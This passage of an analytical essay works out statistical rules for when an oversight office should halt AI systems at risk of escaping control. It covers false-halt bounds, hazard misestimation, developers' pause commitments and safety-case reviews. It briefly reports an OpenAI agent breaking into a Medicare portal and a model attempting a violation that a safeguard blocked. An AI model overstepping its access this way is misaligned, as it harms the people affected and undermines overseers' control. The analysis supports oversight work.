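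The director has a seven-day limit because work would otherwise continue for as long as the director remained undecided. OpenAI adopted a much faster version for its own research in August. According to Help Net Security, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company has also shortened the time it takes to halt research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central system, Control Room, that blocks a job's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room itself fails, every job loses access to the models. These figures come from one company's research infrastructure, so the office could not use 35 seconds as its own deadline.

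### Limiting false halts under continuous checking

Frequent checking makes false halts more likely. Suppose the office runs a fresh test every month and halts whenever it sees a result that only 5 percent of safe systems would produce. A safe system then has a 46 percent chance of a false halt within a year and a 95 percent chance within five years.

A running product of likelihood ratios avoids this. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* explains it with a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis under test, here that the systems are safe. With the stronger test, each flag multiplies the gambler's money by 8 and each clean result by 2/9. If the systems are safe, one test in ten gives a flag, so the average multiplier is

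0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2/9 = 1.

The bets are fair, so the gambler cannot expect to make money however long the game lasts. If the gambler stopped at 20 and reached it with more than 5 percent of safe systems, the average holding would be above 1, which fair bets cannot produce. An office that halts a system when the product reaches 20 will therefore halt at most 5 percent of safe systems, even if it checks every day indefinitely. The general result, known as Ville's inequality, is that halting when the product reaches 1/α limits the share of safe systems halted to at most α.

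The bound holds even if the office is wrong about how often the test flags dangerous systems, since that figure affects only how soon a justified halt comes. The bound fails if the office underestimates how often the test flags safe systems. If the test actually flags 20 percent of them, the average multiplier is 1.78, so the gambler's money grows on average even when every model is safe. Correlated results can also break the bound, because each multiplier has to be fair given all earlier results.

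In the constant-hazard example, the odds of danger have to rise 5.94-fold before a halt, from a probability of 1 percent to 5.7 percent. The bound therefore limits false halts to 17 percent of safe systems (1/5.94). The actual figure is 12 percent, because continued control also lowers the odds. A law that required the office to wait for a factor of 20 would raise the threshold to a probability of 17 percent and reduce the share of dangerous systems halted in time from 70 to 55 percent. The rule would lose about a tenth of its value. With an evidence rate of 0.5 a year, a justified alarm would take about six years on average (ln 20 divided by 0.5).

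If the threshold falls over time, the bound has to use its lowest value. In the example rule, the last threshold is 1.2 percent, which is below the starting probability of 2 percent, so the bound doesn't limit false halts and the office has to calculate them directly.

### What happens if the hazard is wrong

Most of the models discussed so far assume that the office knows how the chance of losing control changes over time. Campbell and colleagues, for example, give their observer the probability distribution of the deadline. The office has only an estimate, so it should test how badly the rule performs when that estimate is wrong.

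Take the constant-hazard example again, with C/B at 0.01, a starting probability of 1 percent, I at 0.5 and a true hazard of 0.1 a year. By the earlier formula, with o for the starting odds, 1/99, and m for the threshold odds, the rule is worth

p × (m/o)^(−λ/I) × (1 − (C/B)/m).

The office uses its mistaken hazard to set m, but the λ in this formula is the true one. Assume for now that the office still counts continued control correctly when it updates the odds. With hazards of 0.1, 0.01 and 1, the thresholds are odds of 0.06, 0.51 and 0.015, and the values are:

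- correct hazard: 0.01 × 5.94^(−0.2) × (1 − 0.01/0.06) = 0.00584
- ten times too low: 0.01 × 50.5^(−0.2) × (1 − 0.01/0.51) = 0.00447
- ten times too high: 0.01 × 1.485^(−0.2) × (1 − 0.01/0.015) = 0.00308

| Hazard the office assumes | Halting threshold | Dangerous systems halted in time | Safe systems halted | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34% | 46% | 1% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 9.9% | 62% | 6% | 3% |
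| 0.1 (correct) | 5.7% | 70% | 12% | none |
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 78% | 23% | 5% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 92% | 62% | 47% |

Misjudging how fast control is disappearing by a factor of two hardly matters. When the error is a factor of ten, the office does worse if it overestimates the speed than if it underestimates it. Overestimating leads it to catch nearly every dangerous system but also halt 62 percent of the safe ones, which initially outnumber the dangerous ones 99 to 1.

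If the office also uses the wrong hazard when it weighs continued control as evidence, the losses are slightly smaller, at 16 and 44 percent, because the two mistakes partly cancel. An office that overestimates the hazard halts at lower odds, but it also treats each year under control as stronger evidence of safety than it is.

When the hazard λ exceeds the evidence rate I, the order reverses, and underestimating the hazard loses more value than overestimating it. The two errors lose the same amount when λ = I. The value is then proportional to u × (1 − u), where u is the break-even odds divided by the threshold odds. Assuming a hazard ten times too low gives u = 1/11 and assuming one ten times too high gives u = 10/11, so each loses 67 percent. If the true hazard is 1 a year and I is 0.5, the tenfold underestimate loses 84 percent and the tenfold overestimate loses 71 percent.

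The order also reverses if the office starts out more worried. Above a starting probability of about 2 percent, an office that assumes a hazard of 1 halts at once, and its false halts waste less because more of the systems are dangerous. At 3 percent, this mistake loses only 7 percent of the value, while the opposite mistake still loses 23 percent. Assuming the worst about λ when in doubt is therefore good advice only in some cases, and the office can check whether it is in one of them.

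### Commitment and discretion

A written rule restrains an office only if the office will follow it even when halting is hard. The best-known attempt at such a rule is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, whose safety levels "implicitly" required the company to pause training if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

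Version 3.0 dropped the unconditional pledge in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies this by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In the break-even rule, S is small when only one company halts, because the danger continues elsewhere. If S is 0.1, the odds of danger have to exceed 1 to 10, instead of 1 to 100, before a halt is worth ordering. The lost safety research would also raise C.

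In its policy, Anthropic now promises delay in two cases, both involving models that can replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress. In the first case, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that catastrophic risk is contained. A halt by one company would achieve the most in these cases. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies, and it has then promised only to "strongly consider" a pause.

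People disagree about how much changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who had pushed for the new version, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. It also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding promise. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy replies that the old text clearly read as unconditional, so the change was "massive". A promise that its author can revise at will is binding mainly because revising it would be embarrassing, and it would be more embarrassing if outsiders took the promise literally.

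A company left to its own discretion can still pause. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, nine months after it dropped the pledge. Its shares jumped on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, so investors at least did not treat the pause as a disaster. But a rival deciding whether to slow down could not have relied on that pause in advance. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make a commitment if Anthropic can't.

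In the hazard calculation, an office with discretion loses 23 percent of the rule's value if it keeps finding reasons to wait and its threshold drifts from 5.7 to 34 percent. An office loses 47 percent if it permanently binds itself to a threshold of 1.5 percent because it once overestimated the hazard. An office would do better to commit to the method and to dates for reviewing the inputs, and leave the numbers open to revision between alarms.

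OpenAI's September 2026 proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, is a commitment of this kind, since it specifies a procedure but no number. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

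The office's rule lets systems keep running until the evidence of danger is strong enough, whereas OpenAI's proposal stops a training run unless somebody has made an acceptable argument that it is safe. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague outside the team that wrote the argument must look for flaws in it, and several senior leaders review it, each with a veto. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If a new finding threatens the safety argument, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect at once.

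Suppose each of three reviewers would veto 10 percent of safe runs and approve half of the dangerous ones, and any one veto stops a run. If they judge independently, they stop 27 percent of safe runs and let through 12.5 percent of dangerous ones. Approval then has a likelihood ratio of 0.17, compared with 0.56 for a single reviewer. But the reviewers all read the same document and work for the same company, so the real improvement is probably much smaller.

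The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends safety reviews to each step from research to public release. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. That would improve the rule, because a blocked attempt can reveal as much about the model as a successful one.

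None of this specifies how probable danger has to be before a veto is right. Two companies could follow the same procedure, with one halting at a 1 percent probability of danger and the other at 50 percent. A safety case would be more useful to the office if it also included the estimated probability of danger, the hazard and the halt delay.

A company's board can also abandon any procedure it has adopted. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether we lose control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Only an outside authority can require them to. That authority could also apply the rule to every developer at once, which would raise S and so answer Anthropic's objection.

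### Errors that show up in the record

If an office double-counts correlated evidence, its estimate will rise with the number of runs even when no new set-ups are added. The office can check for this error by recalculating with one result per set-up. If the estimate drops sharply, as it did from 94 to 6 percent in the earlier example based on AISI's runs, most of the apparent certainty came from repetition.

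One error is to treat a lack of warnings as evidence of safety. It shows up when the estimate of danger falls during months when no test ran or a monitor was switched off. For almost two months after an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal, no breach was reported, but that was little evidence of safety.

If the threshold rises after each alarm, the dates of the changes will show it. Anthropic helps by publishing a change log, which records that it downgraded a threshold for autonomous replication to a "checkpoint" for further evaluation in 2024, and revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July. Anthropic says the automated research threshold has been hard to define in measurable terms, which is believable. But an outsider can't tell from the log alone whether the company had learned something or its models had come close to the threshold. Whenever the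 office adopts a new threshold, it could publish what the old one would have required, and apply the old one to any alarm it has already received.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether the rule is good, though the public will be tempted to judge it that way. With the best threshold, 5.7 percent, 94 percent of halts are false even if every input is right. With a far too eager threshold of 1.5 percent, 98.5 percent are false, so a halt is only 1.04 times as likely to be false under the bad rule. A missed halt is slightly stronger evidence, because the best rule misses 30 percent of dangerous systems and a rule with a threshold of 34 percent misses 54 percent, or 1.8 times as many. It is much more informative to test the inputs by timing halt drills, measuring flag rates on new model organisms and comparing forecasts of lost control with what happened.

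### When the inputs are invented

An obvious objection to all this is that nobody has measured B, C or λ, so the threshold is a guess with a decimal point. The best reply is that a decision to wait depends on these quantities whether or not anyone writes them down, and we can run the model backwards to see what the decision assumes. If waiting is right at odds o, those odds must be below the halting threshold. With a constant hazard and o above break-even, this means

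λ < I / (o × B/C − 1).

The table uses an evidence rate of 0.5 a year. Each of the last two columns holds the other unknown fixed.

| Probability of danger that the official accepts | Highest hazard at which waiting is right, if C/B is 1/100 | Highest B/C at which waiting is right, if the hazard is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12 a year | 114 |
| 10% | 0.05 a year | 54 |
| 25% | 0.015 a year | 18 |
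| 50% | 0.005 a year | 6 |

If an official accepts a 10 percent probability of danger and a C/B of 1/100 but still wants to wait, they are assuming a hazard below 0.05 a year. Dangerous systems would then have less than a 22 percent chance of escaping control within five years. Others can ask why the official believes this, and which security measures or laws make it true. If the official also refuses a pause that would lose only a tenth of C a year, with no added losses from stopping and restarting, they are assuming a hazard below 0.01 a year.

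The same test applies to people who want a permanent halt. Someone who would order one at a 2 percent probability of danger, with the same C/B and evidence rate, is assuming a hazard above 0.48 a year, which means at least a 38 percent chance that dangerous systems escape within the first year. They might instead think that C/B is lower or that the tests are nearly worthless, and they should say which assumption they are making.

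This reply shows that the guesses are unavoidable, but it doesn't improve them. A decision gives one inequality with four unknowns (the odds, C/B, I and λ), and a determined official can always adjust one to fit. Someone who sincerely believes λ is 0.001 will pass the test, and no data yet exist to prove them wrong. The inequality also assumes that the official weighs everyone's losses. A company that waits may count its own lost revenue in full but only a small part of the harm to everybody else. If so, its decision reveals little about how fast it thinks control is disappearing.
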